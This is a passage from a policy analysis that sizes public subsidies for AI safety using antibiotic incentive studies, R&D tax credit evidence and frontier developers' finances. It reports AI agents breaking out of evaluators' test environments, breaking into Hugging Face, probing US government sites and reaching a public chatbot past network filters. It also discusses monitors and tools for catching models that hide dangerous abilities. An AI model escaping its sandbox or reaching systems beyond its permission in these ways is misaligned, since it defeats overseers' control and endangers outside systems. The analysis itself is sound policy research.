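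Part of the gap probably arises because the simulated investors appear to have ignored most of the cost of failed projects. But the elasticities are no better a guide to what a large antibiotic reward would do, mainly because they come from changes of tens of per cent in markets where most drugs already make money, whereas antibiotics start from a loss. Sales of $46 million a year cover only about a sixth of the $1.6 billion that a developer needs in the O'Neill Review's base case. Raising sales by half would still leave the project far short, and few companies would change their minds, yet the formula predicts 10% to 20% more drugs. Income of $363 million a year is worth $2.1 billion, which is more than the developer needs. The response to a growing reward may therefore be close to nothing at first and then large, as it was in DRIVE-AB's simulation.

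The increase also depends on the starting revenue. If that is the median of $16 million instead of the average, the same target multiplies the number of drugs by 2.0 or 4.1. If developers expect to do as well as the two best sellers did in 2024, the target adds only 6% to 13% to the number of drugs. Nobody has measured what developers expect. Dubois and colleagues also measured the total market for competing drugs, while a reward raises the income of each drug however many arrive. Correcting for this difference raises their multiple from 1.6 to about 1.9.

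None of these corrections accounts for the state of the science. If new antibiotic classes are scarce partly because good ideas are scarce, more revenue will bring more attempts but a smaller share of them will succeed, and the multiple will be smaller than any of the corrected figures.

### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-known pull incentive that governments have publicly paid out is the advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines, which protect children against a common cause of pneumonia and meningitis. Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007, and the scheme opened in 2009 under Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries.

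A company that promised to supply doses for ten years received a share of the fund equal to its promised yearly supply divided by the goal of 200 million doses a year. A company that promised 30 million doses a year received 15% of the fund, or $225 million. It received the money as a subsidy on its early doses and had to sell all later ones for no more than $3.50 each.

GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer, the first two suppliers, each promised 30 million doses. Their vaccines were already in late trials when the donors designed the scheme, and European regulators approved both in 2009. Sales in rich countries had justified the research, so the commitment did not cause the vaccines to be developed. It did give the companies a reason to build enough capacity for poor countries and accept a low price there.

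The programme worked well on those terms. Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder estimated in 2020 that it had immunised more than 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives. They compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea and had no such commitment, and found that poor countries caught up with the rest of the world several years sooner on the pneumococcal vaccine. This suggests that the commitment helped, though the two vaccines also differed in cost and in how easily manufacturers could expand supply.

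The scheme's effect on research is harder to see. A third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified at the end of 2019, ten years after the scheme opened. It is the only one of the three for which the promised subsidy could plausibly have motivated most of the development. One vaccine in a decade, also supported by Gates Foundation grants, is too little evidence to calculate an elasticity from.

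England's pilot resembles the vaccine commitment in this respect. Both of its antibiotics were on sale before the payments began, so the payments could not have prompted the research.

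## What AI developers spend on safety and how firms respond to research subsidies

To size a subsidy for AI safety, a government would need to know what each *frontier AI developer* (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) spends on safety now, what more safety would cost it, and how it would respond to public money. Developers do not publish their safety budgets. Several events show what they have done when safety was expensive, but dollar figures are rarely available. The best studies of research subsidies cover ordinary companies rather than frontier AI developers.

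### Anthropic's accounts

The fullest figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and filed on 26 October 2026 to list its shares. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) describes the filing as the first largely audited look at the finances of a leading AI company. A week later Anthropic added its third-quarter results, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) covers in detail. The computing figures below come from the research firm Sacra or follow from the ratios it gives.

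| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | –$1.7bn |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | +$1.0bn |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | –$0.6bn |

Computing made up 56% of Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter, and its computing costs for the first nine months were 4.3 times those of a year earlier. About half of the third-quarter computing cost, $5.0 billion, was for capacity rented at short notice, which is much more expensive than capacity under the company's multi-year contracts. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing.

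None of these figures isolates safety, and no frontier developer appears to have published the share of its budget that it spends on safety. The computing bill covers training new models and running experiments as well as serving customers. Strauss and O'Reilly add that Anthropic does not report how much of its contracted capacity it uses.

Information on staff is just as scarce. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报 [Beijing Business Today], 2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to other teams after its models broke out of test environments run by outside evaluators. The Chinese word for one of the destinations can mean either safety or security. Assuming each engineer costs $1 million a year, the transferred staff would cost $150 million a year, or about 0.4% of a year's spending on computing at the third-quarter rate. Counting safety staff would therefore miss most of the cost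 of any safety work that needs a lot of computing.

### What counts as safety

Four kinds of work could qualify for a subsidy.

- Alignment research tries to make models behave as their developers intend.
- Testing looks for dangerous abilities or behaviour before a model's release.
- Security stops outsiders from stealing a model, and stops the model from reaching systems it should not.
- Monitoring watches what models do while they work, so that staff can step in.

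Public figures exist for only two of them, and both concern OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by the *New Yorker*, reports that OpenAI's main long-term alignment team received about 1% to 2% of the company's computing, on its oldest hardware. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. OpenAI monitors its stronger models when they use tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), and it monitors all tool use by Astra, its most capable line. It has not disclosed what share of its total computing is monitored.

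The table shows how much estimates of safety spending depend on the definition of safety. It applies the two OpenAI figures, with 1.5% for alignment research, to Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill. No company has reported these totals.

| What counts as safety | Share of all computing | Cost per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research only | 1.5% | $0.15bn |
| Alignment research and monitoring, if a tenth of computing is monitored | 3.5% | $0.35bn |
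| Alignment research and monitoring, if half of computing is monitored | 11.5% | $1.1bn |

The broadest total is almost eight times the narrowest, excluding testing and security, which have no public figures. Some of this work pays for itself, because a company's models are its main asset to protect from theft and customers prefer a model that follows instructions. A subsidy covering all safety work would therefore fund much *baseline spending*, meaning what the firm would have spent without the subsidy. A subsidy limited to alignment research would leave out the monitoring that catches misbehavior in today's models.

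### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI halted some of its work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI then suspended some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. It wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures for the cost or the delays.

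On 25 September, OpenAI announced the second pause, which covered training and evaluation of its most capable models. Five days earlier, an agent in a test environment had used a gap in the network filters to reach a public chatbot. Beijing Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that reviewers received it three minutes later. ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to other companies kept running, but OpenAI abandoned the training run involved. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that on 28 September OpenAI also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

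The direct cost of such a pause may be modest. Anthropic's third-quarter computing cost about $107 million a day. If a company with that bill left a fifth of its machines idle for a week, it would waste about $150 million, or 0.9% of the quarter's revenue. The fifth is a guess, and OpenAI probably wasted less, because machines freed by the pause could serve customers or do other research. OpenAI was so short of computing earlier in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The larger costs were probably the abandoned run and the delay to later models, and outsiders can't value either.

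OpenAI announced that it was pausing training of its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It paused without compensation, so its managers presumably expected to lose more by continuing, counting lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation as well as harm to others. A subsidy for the pause would have paid for something the company did anyway. We can't tell from this episode how long a pause OpenAI would accept, or whether it would stop for a risk that nobody outside had noticed.

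The cost of a pause also depends on what rivals do. Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with other developers, though agreement might be difficult. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's share filing as taking a similar position and concludes that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. A company that pauses alone loses time and falls behind its rivals, and a subsidy offered to it alone would have to cover both losses.

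### The promise of a fifth of computing

OpenAI's earlier promise is a better guide to what happens when safety competes with other uses of the same computers. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

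OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the 20% of computing power it had been promised, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work who spoke to Fortune (2024). It drew instead on the company's ordinary computing budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and got far less. One of the sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant a fifth every year, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 and folded its work into other research (Goldman, 2024).

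Even if the promise had been kept, the promised amount would soon have become a smaller share of total computing, because it was based on the computing secured by one date. Anthropic's computing expense grew 4.3 times in a year. At that rate, an amount equal to 20% of one year's computing would be less than 5% of the next year's.

The episode suggests that OpenAI's managers thought the computing was more valuable in other teams, even after a public commitment. It does not show how much more valuable, and outsiders cannot tell whether the alignment team could have used the full fifth productively. The more useful lesson for drafting a subsidy is that a promised share of computing can easily go undelivered when nobody has fixed the total, the period or the type of machine.

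### Audits without payment

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, note that "super intelligence" here means AI. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

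The government offered no payment for any of this. Some safety measures evidently need no subsidy, and audits are likely to be among the cheapest. Nobody has published what the audits will cost, but one costing $100 million a year would equal only about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

The companies may also have signed to avoid stricter rules. President Trump said in the week before the signing that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If the companies did sign for that reason, their consent would not show how much a government would have to pay them to accept audits that could stop a release. They also signed before the control standards existed, so they didn't know how demanding the audits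 would be.

### What research tax credits have bought

A research tax credit cuts a company's tax bill by a percentage of what it spends on qualifying research. Many countries pay the credit in cash to companies that owe no tax. Like a research grant, the credit is a push incentive.

Governments do not usually give tax credits at random, so economists study rule changes that affected some firms but not similar ones. They usually report an elasticity, which here is the percentage increase in research for each 1% fall in its after-tax cost. For a small credit that covers all qualifying research, the elasticity also roughly equals the dollars of extra research per public dollar. Larger credits produce less extra research per public dollar, because the government also pays its percentage on research the firm would have done anyway.

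A British reform of 2008 supplied two of the best tests by opening a generous scheme for small and medium-sized companies to larger ones.

- Irem Guceri and Li Liu, in *Effectiveness of Fiscal Incentives for R&D* (2019), compared newly eligible companies with ones that remained too large. They found an elasticity of about 1.6, and more than £1 of extra research for each £1 of lost tax.
- Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Elias Einiö and colleagues, in *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023), compared companies just below the new limit on assets with companies just above it. Their elasticity was about 4, though the data were consistent with anything above 1.1. Patents rose too.

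With a credit worth 20% of research costs, an elasticity of 1.6 implies about $1.20 of extra research per public dollar. An elasticity of 4 implies about $2.20, and an elasticity of 1.1 implies about 90 cents.

Firms respond to research subsidies partly because they lack cash. In 2004, Canada let more small companies claim a higher research tax credit. *Tax Credits and Small Firm R&D Spending* (2020), by Ajay Agrawal, Carlos Rosell and Timothy Simcoe, found that eligible firms increased research spending by 17%, and that the effect was larger for firms that received the credit as a cash refund.

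For large companies the evidence is weaker and more mixed. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues attribute their high elasticity to the small size of the firms they studied, since smaller companies find it harder to borrow. That would imply a weaker response from large companies. But in 2020 Britain's tax authority, HMRC, estimated that each £1 of tax relief led to £0.60 to £1.28 of extra research under the scheme for small and medium-sized companies, and £2.40 to £2.70 under the one used mainly by large companies. The large-company credit was much less generous, so less of the money went on research that would have happened anyway. HMRC's figures also rest on statistical models of how companies respond to costs, which are less convincing than a comparison of companies on either side of a threshold.

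#### Relabelled spending

A company can also get a research tax break by relabelling other spending as research. China taxed companies at 15% instead of 25% if, among other conditions, their research spending exceeded a set percentage of sales. Many firms reported research spending just above that threshold. Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu and colleagues, in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), estimated that 24% of the reported research was relabelled, mostly from administrative expenses.

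That share applies to all reported research, not only to the increase. Suppose a firm spends $100 million on research, and a 20% credit with an elasticity of 1.6 raises the reported figure to $132 million. If 24% of that were relabelled, real research would still be about $100 million, and the government would have paid $26 million without increasing it. The British results are more reassuring, since relabelled office costs do not produce patents. But HMRC estimated that error and fraud accounted for about a quarter of the value of claims under its scheme for smaller companies in 2020–21, compared with about 4% under the other scheme.

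Companies could relabel ordinary spending as AI safety more easily than as most other kinds of research, because so much safety work also improves the product. In the illustration based on Anthropic's computing bill, a 20% credit would pay about $30 million a quarter if only alignment research counted, and about $230 million under the broadest definition. If the company changed only its accounts, the extra $200 million would buy no additional safety. Tax inspectors would also have no measure like patent counts to check the claims against.

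### Why AI developers may respond differently

No study has measured how a frontier developer's safety spending responds to a subsidy. Most firms in the tax credit studies were short of money, whereas the leading AI developers lack computing power. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. A refund that lets a small Canadian firm hire another engineer would not relieve any shortage at Anthropic.

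Developers also can't buy much more computing capacity quickly, even with more money. Strauss and O'Reilly report that Anthropic usually contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a credit announced now would add little capacity at normal prices before the end of 2027. Until then, the company could expand safety work only by renting machines at short notice or taking them from other work.

Moving computers from other work to a safety experiment costs a company more than the bill for running them. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned $1.72 of revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. At that average rate, a subsidy that refunded the whole cost of a safety experiment would still leave the company 72 cents of revenue worse off for each dollar of computing. The loss could be larger if the computers would otherwise have served customers, and smaller if they would have run a minor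 experiment. Tax credits typically refund much less than the whole cost.

Skilled people are also scarce. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee found that much of the increase in American research funding went into higher salaries, so the usual estimates of the funding's effect might be 30% to 50% too high. Salaries could absorb even more of a subsidy for alignment research, where a few companies compete for a small number of experienced researchers, at least until more people train for the work.

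Competition also affects how companies respond to a subsidy. An ordinary tax credit encourages a company to do more work that helps it compete. Much safety work doesn't help a company compete, and some of it slows the company down. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as arguing in its filing that it will fall behind its competitors unless its models help build their successors. A company that believes this might accept a safety credit, do no more safety work than before and spend the money on training.

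A subsidy open to every developer could work better than the tax credit studies suggest if each company is limiting its safety spending mainly because it fears the others won't match an increase. The studies don't test this, because they compare companies that received a credit with companies that did not.

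## Ways to calculate a subsidy for AI safety

An antibiotic developer receives the reward when a regulator approves the drug, and approval is hard to dispute. No regulator certifies that an AI system is safe, so a government that wants to subsidise safety must first decide what to pay for. It could pay for a defined result, for spending on safety work, for the time a company loses by being careful, or for a reduction in risk. Each option requires a different calculation, and each calculation lacks at least one input that the antibiotic studies had.

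### Deciding what to pay for

Approval is an imperfect test even for antibiotics, but an independent agency applies it under rules that companies know before they invest. Few results in AI safety can be judged by a test like that.

In *AI safety prizes* (2026), Oscar Delaney is most optimistic about prizes for hardware for checking how data centres use their computers, such as devices that would limit a data centre to running existing models, because engineers can specify such hardware in detail. Control research, which looks for ways to catch a model that works against its operators, is harder to specify, but a funder could pay for a monitor that flags a minimum share of a stronger model's malicious actions within a fixed computing budget. Delaney doubts that anyone could specify a solution to alignment in advance, so a panel of researchers would have to judge any proposed solution, perhaps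 for a grand prize of billions of dollars.

Developers may not trust a panel to judge a prize fairly. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay that proposes billions of dollars in rewards for safety results, describes a contest in which the XPRIZE foundation changed the rules midway. Several teams met the published criteria but failed a subjective round of judging, and XPRIZE paid no grand prize. A developer who expects similar treatment will value a $1 billion prize at much less than $1 billion, just as an antibiotic company discounts a subscription that a later government might cancel.

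With a precise definition, by contrast, companies will build whatever passes the test. A monitor could score well on the published cases and miss others. The funder can keep some cases secret, but then it needs a tester that companies trust. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a fund to pay such testers, who would need strong security and a record of finding weaknesses in models.

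### A prize for a defined result

Suppose a government wants a tool that detects when a model is hiding a dangerous ability from its testers. An independent laboratory could check the tool on models in which researchers have planted hidden abilities. According to Delaney, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tried something similar in a contest, planting a hidden trigger in a public model and offering a $50,000 prize for finding it.

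Arnesen's entry formula for vaccines gives the size of the prize. The Center for Global Development has since turned it into an online calculator, described in *How Big Should a Pull Incentive Be?*. The table uses invented inputs, a 70% target chance of at least one success and a cost of $20 million per attempt, enough for ten engineers at $1 million each and $10 million of computing.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts needed | Prize if each company makes one attempt | Prize if one company makes them all |
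|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 59.6 | $1,703m | $3,267m |
| 5% | 23.5 | $671m | $1,267m |
| 10% | 11.4 | $327m | $600m |
| 20% | 5.4 | $154m | $267m |
| 40% | 2.4 | $67m | $100m |

Each time the chance of success halves, the prize roughly doubles. At a 10% chance of success, three companies sharing the attempts would need a prize of about $381 million, so having a few competitors affects the prize less than misjudging the chance of success. A real chance that no such tool can work would raise the prize further, as it did for the cattle vaccine.

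The wait for payment matters less for AI safety than for antibiotics. If the winner collected the prize two years after starting and its investors wanted a 20% annual return, the prize would have to rise from $327 million to $470 million. An antibiotic's ten-year wait almost triples the payment.

A frontier developer would also need a larger prize than a start-up would. If Anthropic took the $10 million of computing from paying customers, it would lose about $17 million of revenue, so its attempt would cost $27 million instead of $20 million. Attempts by outsiders may therefore cost less, and Delaney suggests limiting some prizes to people outside the frontier companies. But outsiders have less access to the strongest models, which the tool has to work on.

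An advance market commitment would be a poor way to pay for a testing tool, because it would subsidise each use. Vaccine buyers want a vaccine that works, but the buyers of a testing tool would be the companies whose models it tests, and they might prefer a lenient one. The payment should therefore depend on what the tool detects, or on the choices of auditors who do not work for those companies.

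#### The proposals on offer

Most published proposals for prizes name a sum without deriving it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests rewards "on the scale of millions or billions of dollars" for safety breakthroughs. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, writing in the Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024), asked the British government to put £50 million into prizes and milestone payments for AI assurance technology (tools for testing and monitoring AI systems) and another £10 million into start-ups. With the inputs in the table, £50 million (about $65 million) would pay for one tool, and only if each attempt had about a 40% chance of success.

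The *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*, a bill in the US Congress, would have the National Science Foundation run prizes of at least $1 million each for AI research in general (Office of Senator Cory Booker, 2026). If each attempt had a 10% chance of winning, a $1 million prize would justify spending only about $61,000 per attempt, or three weeks of one engineer's time. Prizes of this size can attract people who want recognition, but they can't pay for a serious programme.

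In August 2026, the Center for Global Development published a list of seven pull incentives that it had designed for philanthropists, costing $10 billion to $12 billion in total. The list includes incentives for vaccines, water sensors and new uses for old drugs, but none for AI safety.

The formula requires an estimate of the chance of success, and nobody has one for safety research. Unlike drug developers, safety researchers have no systematic record of what they tried and how often it failed. A funder could start with several small prizes and use the number of entrants and successes to estimate the success rate before committing hundreds of millions of dollars.

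### A subsidy to spending

A government can avoid defining a result by paying part of whatever a company spends on safety. If a company would have spent B without help, and the government pays a share s of its costs, spending becomes

B × (1 − s)^(−e)

where e is the price response, the elasticity that economists measure for research tax credits. With s at 20% and e at 1, spending rises by 25%. The government pays 20% of the new total, which is 0.25B, so each public dollar buys one dollar of extra safety work. If e is 0.5, spending rises by only 12% and the government pays 0.22B, or nearly two dollars for each extra dollar of work.

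Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives a reason to expect a low price response for ordinary safety training. He models an AI company that sells its model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. Accidents cost the agencies money and become rarer as safety training data grows, at a rate set by an exponent β. His equations imply that a subsidy to the agencies raises the total safety data behind their products with a price response of 1 / (1 + β), which is always below 1 and equals 0.5 when doubling the data halves the accidents. His model leaves out catastrophic risks, so the response for other kinds of safety work could differ.

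The next table applies a 20% subsidy to a baseline of $1.4 billion a year in safety spending. That baseline comes from the earlier illustration of a company with Anthropic's computing bill, and it includes alignment research and some monitoring. The last column assumes that the government pays only for spending above the baseline.

| Price response | Extra safety spending | Public cost, all spending subsidised | Public cost, only extra spending subsidised |
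|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $350m | $350m | $70m |
| 0.5 | $165m | $313m | $33m |
| 0.25 | $80m | $296m | $16m |
| 0 | $0 | $280m | $0 |

Subsidizing only the extra spending is far cheaper and should work equally well, because the company still gets 20% back on each additional dollar. The subsidy then costs 20 cents per extra dollar, however much the company's spending rises.

By the same formula, the government must pay a share of 1 − 2^(−1/e) of a company's safety spending to double it. That share is 50% at a response of 1, 75% at 0.5 and 94% at 0.25. For the company in the table, this would cost the government between $1.4 billion and $2.6 billion a year if the subsidy covered all safety spending, and half as much if it covered only the added spending.

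#### Finding the baseline

The government cannot observe what a company would have spent without a subsidy, so it has to estimate this, usually from past spending. The US research tax credit, for example, pays 11.1% to 15.8% of qualifying spending above a historical benchmark, according to *Bad Breaks*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

In an industry that grows this fast, past spending is a poor guide to what a company would spend without a subsidy. If unsubsidized safety spending grew as fast as Anthropic's computing bill, a company that would spend $1.4 billion this year without a subsidy would have spent $326 million last year. With a price response of 1, a 20% subsidy on all spending above last year's figure would cost $285 million, compared with $70 million if it covered only spending above $1.4 billion. Most of the $285 million would pay for growth that would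 have happened anyway.

Using last year's spending as the baseline also weakens the incentive. If a company spends an extra $1 million this year under a 25% credit, it gains $250,000 now, but the higher baseline reduces next year's credit by $250,000. At a 10% discount rate, the net gain is worth about $23,000, so the 25% credit works like one of about 2%. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but becomes outdated within a year or two.

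#### Proposed credits and grants

The most specific proposal for a tax credit is *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It would give developers a 25% credit for research in eight areas, from alignment to data privacy, if their spending exceeded the previous year's. Developers would have to publish their findings and a public safety policy, and the credit would expire after ten years.

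In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel explains for the same group how the credit would work. A company with $40 million of qualifying spending would get $10 million. Once its spending passed last year's level, the credit would apply to all of it, not just the increase, so a company that had spent $39 million the year before would receive $10 million for adding $1 million. Haykel argues that the rule prevents the credit from subsidising existing work, but in this example almost all of the credit would be for existing work. He also calls the $10 million a tax-exempt portion of income. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, a $10 million exemption would save the company only $2.1 million.

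An ordinary credit also does nothing for a company that owes no tax. OpenAI's adjusted losses widened in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Haykel suggests making the credit refundable or tradeable for companies in this position.

In *Racing to Safety*, the law professors Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a safety credit, tax breaks for customers who buy secure AI products, and a way to recover tax benefits from unsafe developers. They estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. They base these proposals on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded research on rare diseases. In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) argues that the act worked on rich companies because it changed where they spent their next dollar, and that a safety credit could do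 the same. The comparison leaves out the drug regulator, which decides whether a drug qualifies and later whether it works.

Grants to outside researchers need no baseline, because the government knows whom it is paying. The existing programmes are small. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, runs the £27 million Alignment Project, which made its first 60 awards in February 2026. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that funding, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The whole fund would pay for about eight hours of Anthropic's computing at the third-quarter rate. The AI Safety Fund, which developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023, has just over $10 million, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body.

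This method resembles using innovation elasticities to predict how many new drugs a larger market would bring. Economists could count the drugs and measure the markets, but for AI safety we have no figures for B or e. Companies could supply B by reporting their safety spending to the government under a common definition, and the first years of a credit would give some evidence about e.

### Compensation for delay

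Some safety measures cost little money but a lot of time. A company that holds a model back for a month of extra testing loses the profit the model would have earned, and some customers may leave for a rival. A government could try to cover both losses:

payment = weeks of delay × weekly profit from the new model + profit from customers lost to rivals

The cost to a company of delaying a new model is the revenue the model would have added, minus the cost of running it. Using the company's average profit instead would give the wrong answer. Anthropic lost $44 million a week in the third quarter, so a formula based on average profit would imply that delay saves it money.

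Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026), and OpenAI's at about $50 billion at the end of November (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). The table estimates the cost of a four-week delay using three invented assumptions: the new model would raise revenue by 10%, customers worth 2% of revenue would leave for a year, and the company keeps 42 cents of each dollar of revenue. That is what Anthropic had left in the third quarter after paying for all its computing.

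| Company | Profit lost during the delay | Profit lost from departing customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $0.26bn | $0.68bn | $0.94bn |
| OpenAI | $0.16bn | $0.42bn | $0.58bn |

The result depends mostly on how many customers leave. If 10% left instead of 2%, Anthropic's total would be $3.7 billion. If both companies waited together, neither would lose customers to the other, though both would still lose some to developers that did not wait. Compensating both would then cost $0.42 billion, less than half the cost of compensating Anthropic alone.

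OpenAI's results this autumn show how hard it would be to check such a claim. Its annualised revenue was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, when it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, and EconoTimes reports that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. If that refers to revenue, the shortfall is about $3 billion a quarter. OpenAI could attribute all of it to the delay, but a rival's better product could explain it equally well.

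Compensation would also reward companies for planning early release dates and then missing them. And it could pay for delays that companies would have accepted anyway, such as the one OpenAI accepted in September.

#### The value of a lead

Lost customers are only part of the cost if the first company to develop the most powerful systems wins a lasting advantage. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that gets there earlier is more likely to win a large commercial prize, but faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three companies.

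In Gan's calibration, a company that waits one month longer than its two rivals loses 2.75% of its expected value, before counting the benefit of lower risk. If all three wait, none falls behind and each loses only 0.25%. If each company were worth $1 trillion, an invented figure, waiting would cost one company $27.5 billion if it waited alone, and all three a combined $7.5 billion if they waited together.

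The lower risk also benefits the companies. In the model, when one company waits alone, this benefit just makes up for its loss from the first extra day but covers less and less of the loss from each later day, so the government would have to pay the growing difference. When all three companies slow down together, the benefit greatly exceeds the loss, so they need no payment, only a rule that holds everyone to the slower pace. Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the companies would spend half their computing on research, so these percentages illustrate an argument and do not measure what any company would demand.

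Compensation for delaying an AI model works like the revenue guarantee that Goh and colleagues proposed for antibiotics. They could take the target income from a cost model and the sales from market data, but there are no comparable data on the sales a delayed AI model would have made or on the value of being first.

### The value of the risk removed

The methods so far estimate what a company would need. The most that a government should pay is the value of the harm it prevents:

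value = chance of disaster × share of that chance removed × cost of the disaster

Gan gives an example of the second term. If every company raised the share of its computing spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to 53.6%, a proportional cut of 28.5%. If three companies each spent on computing at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, the extra 20 percentage points would cost them about $36 billion in total over the 18 months that the race lasts in the model. If the disaster would kill one million people, and each death counts as $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use, the harm comes to $10 trillion. The table shows how the return depends on the starting risk, assuming the same proportional cut.

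| Chance of disaster without the extra safety work | Value of the reduction | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.3bn | $0.01 |
| 1% | $28.5bn | $0.80 |
| 25% | $713bn | $20 |
| 75% | $2,140bn | $60 |

Extra safety work on this scale can be a terrible use of money or one of the best available, depending on the starting risk, and it breaks even at about 1.25%. The last two rows use Gan's own cases. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range, not an estimate.

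The method resembles Towse and Silverman Bonnifield's valuation of new antibiotics, which could start from a yearly count of deaths, but no such count exists for AI catastrophes. The highest and lowest estimates for antibiotics differ by a factor of about ten, and experts disagree about the risk of an AI catastrophe by much more. Nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety work reduces that risk.

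*Pulling on AI safety with money* proposes that experts divide imaginary money among possible results to show how much they value each one relative to the others. This could help a funder choose between prizes, but not decide whether the total should be $100 million or $100 billion. Narrower harms, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, are easier to value. A government could estimate what these attacks cost each year and pay for a tool according to how many it stops, much as NICE valued the antibiotic cefiderocol by estimating how many patients it would help.

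### Objections

Companies already profit from some safety work, so a subsidy may pay for what they would do anyway. Tsoy shows that even a developer that cares only about profit has reason to invest in safety, because it can charge business customers more for a safer model. In his economic analysis, subsidising the developer can also leave total safety unchanged. When the developer does more safety training, its customers do less of their own, and the total stays the same until the developer does so much that customers stop altogether.

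But the developer also tends to do too little safety work, because it cannot charge customers for all the benefit that work brings them. The shortfall is probably larger for research that other developers can copy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that developers do too little exploratory safety research because rivals can copy it and because its costs come early. A subsidy should therefore favour work that rivals can use and customers won't pay for.

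*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes a way to find such work. The government would insure developers against catastrophes and use the fees to match their contributions to safety projects, with a larger match for projects that several developers support. Under the usual formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If three developers give $10 million each, the project receives $90 million, of which the government provides $60 million. If one developer gives $30 million, the government adds nothing. Developers could agree to back projects that improve all their products, so someone would have to check that the projects concern safety.

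#### Safety work that speeds up the race

Some safety research also makes models more capable, and scores on many safety benchmarks rise just because models improve. Arbel calls this the most serious objection to research subsidies. He replies that companies already have enough incentive to invest in capability, so it would make no sense for them to risk their reputations by diverting a modest safety credit into it, and that audits could catch those who tried. His reply is convincing for a small credit. But a credit large enough to double safety spending would be worth more than $1 billion a year to a company like the one in the table, which would create a considerable temptation to divert it.

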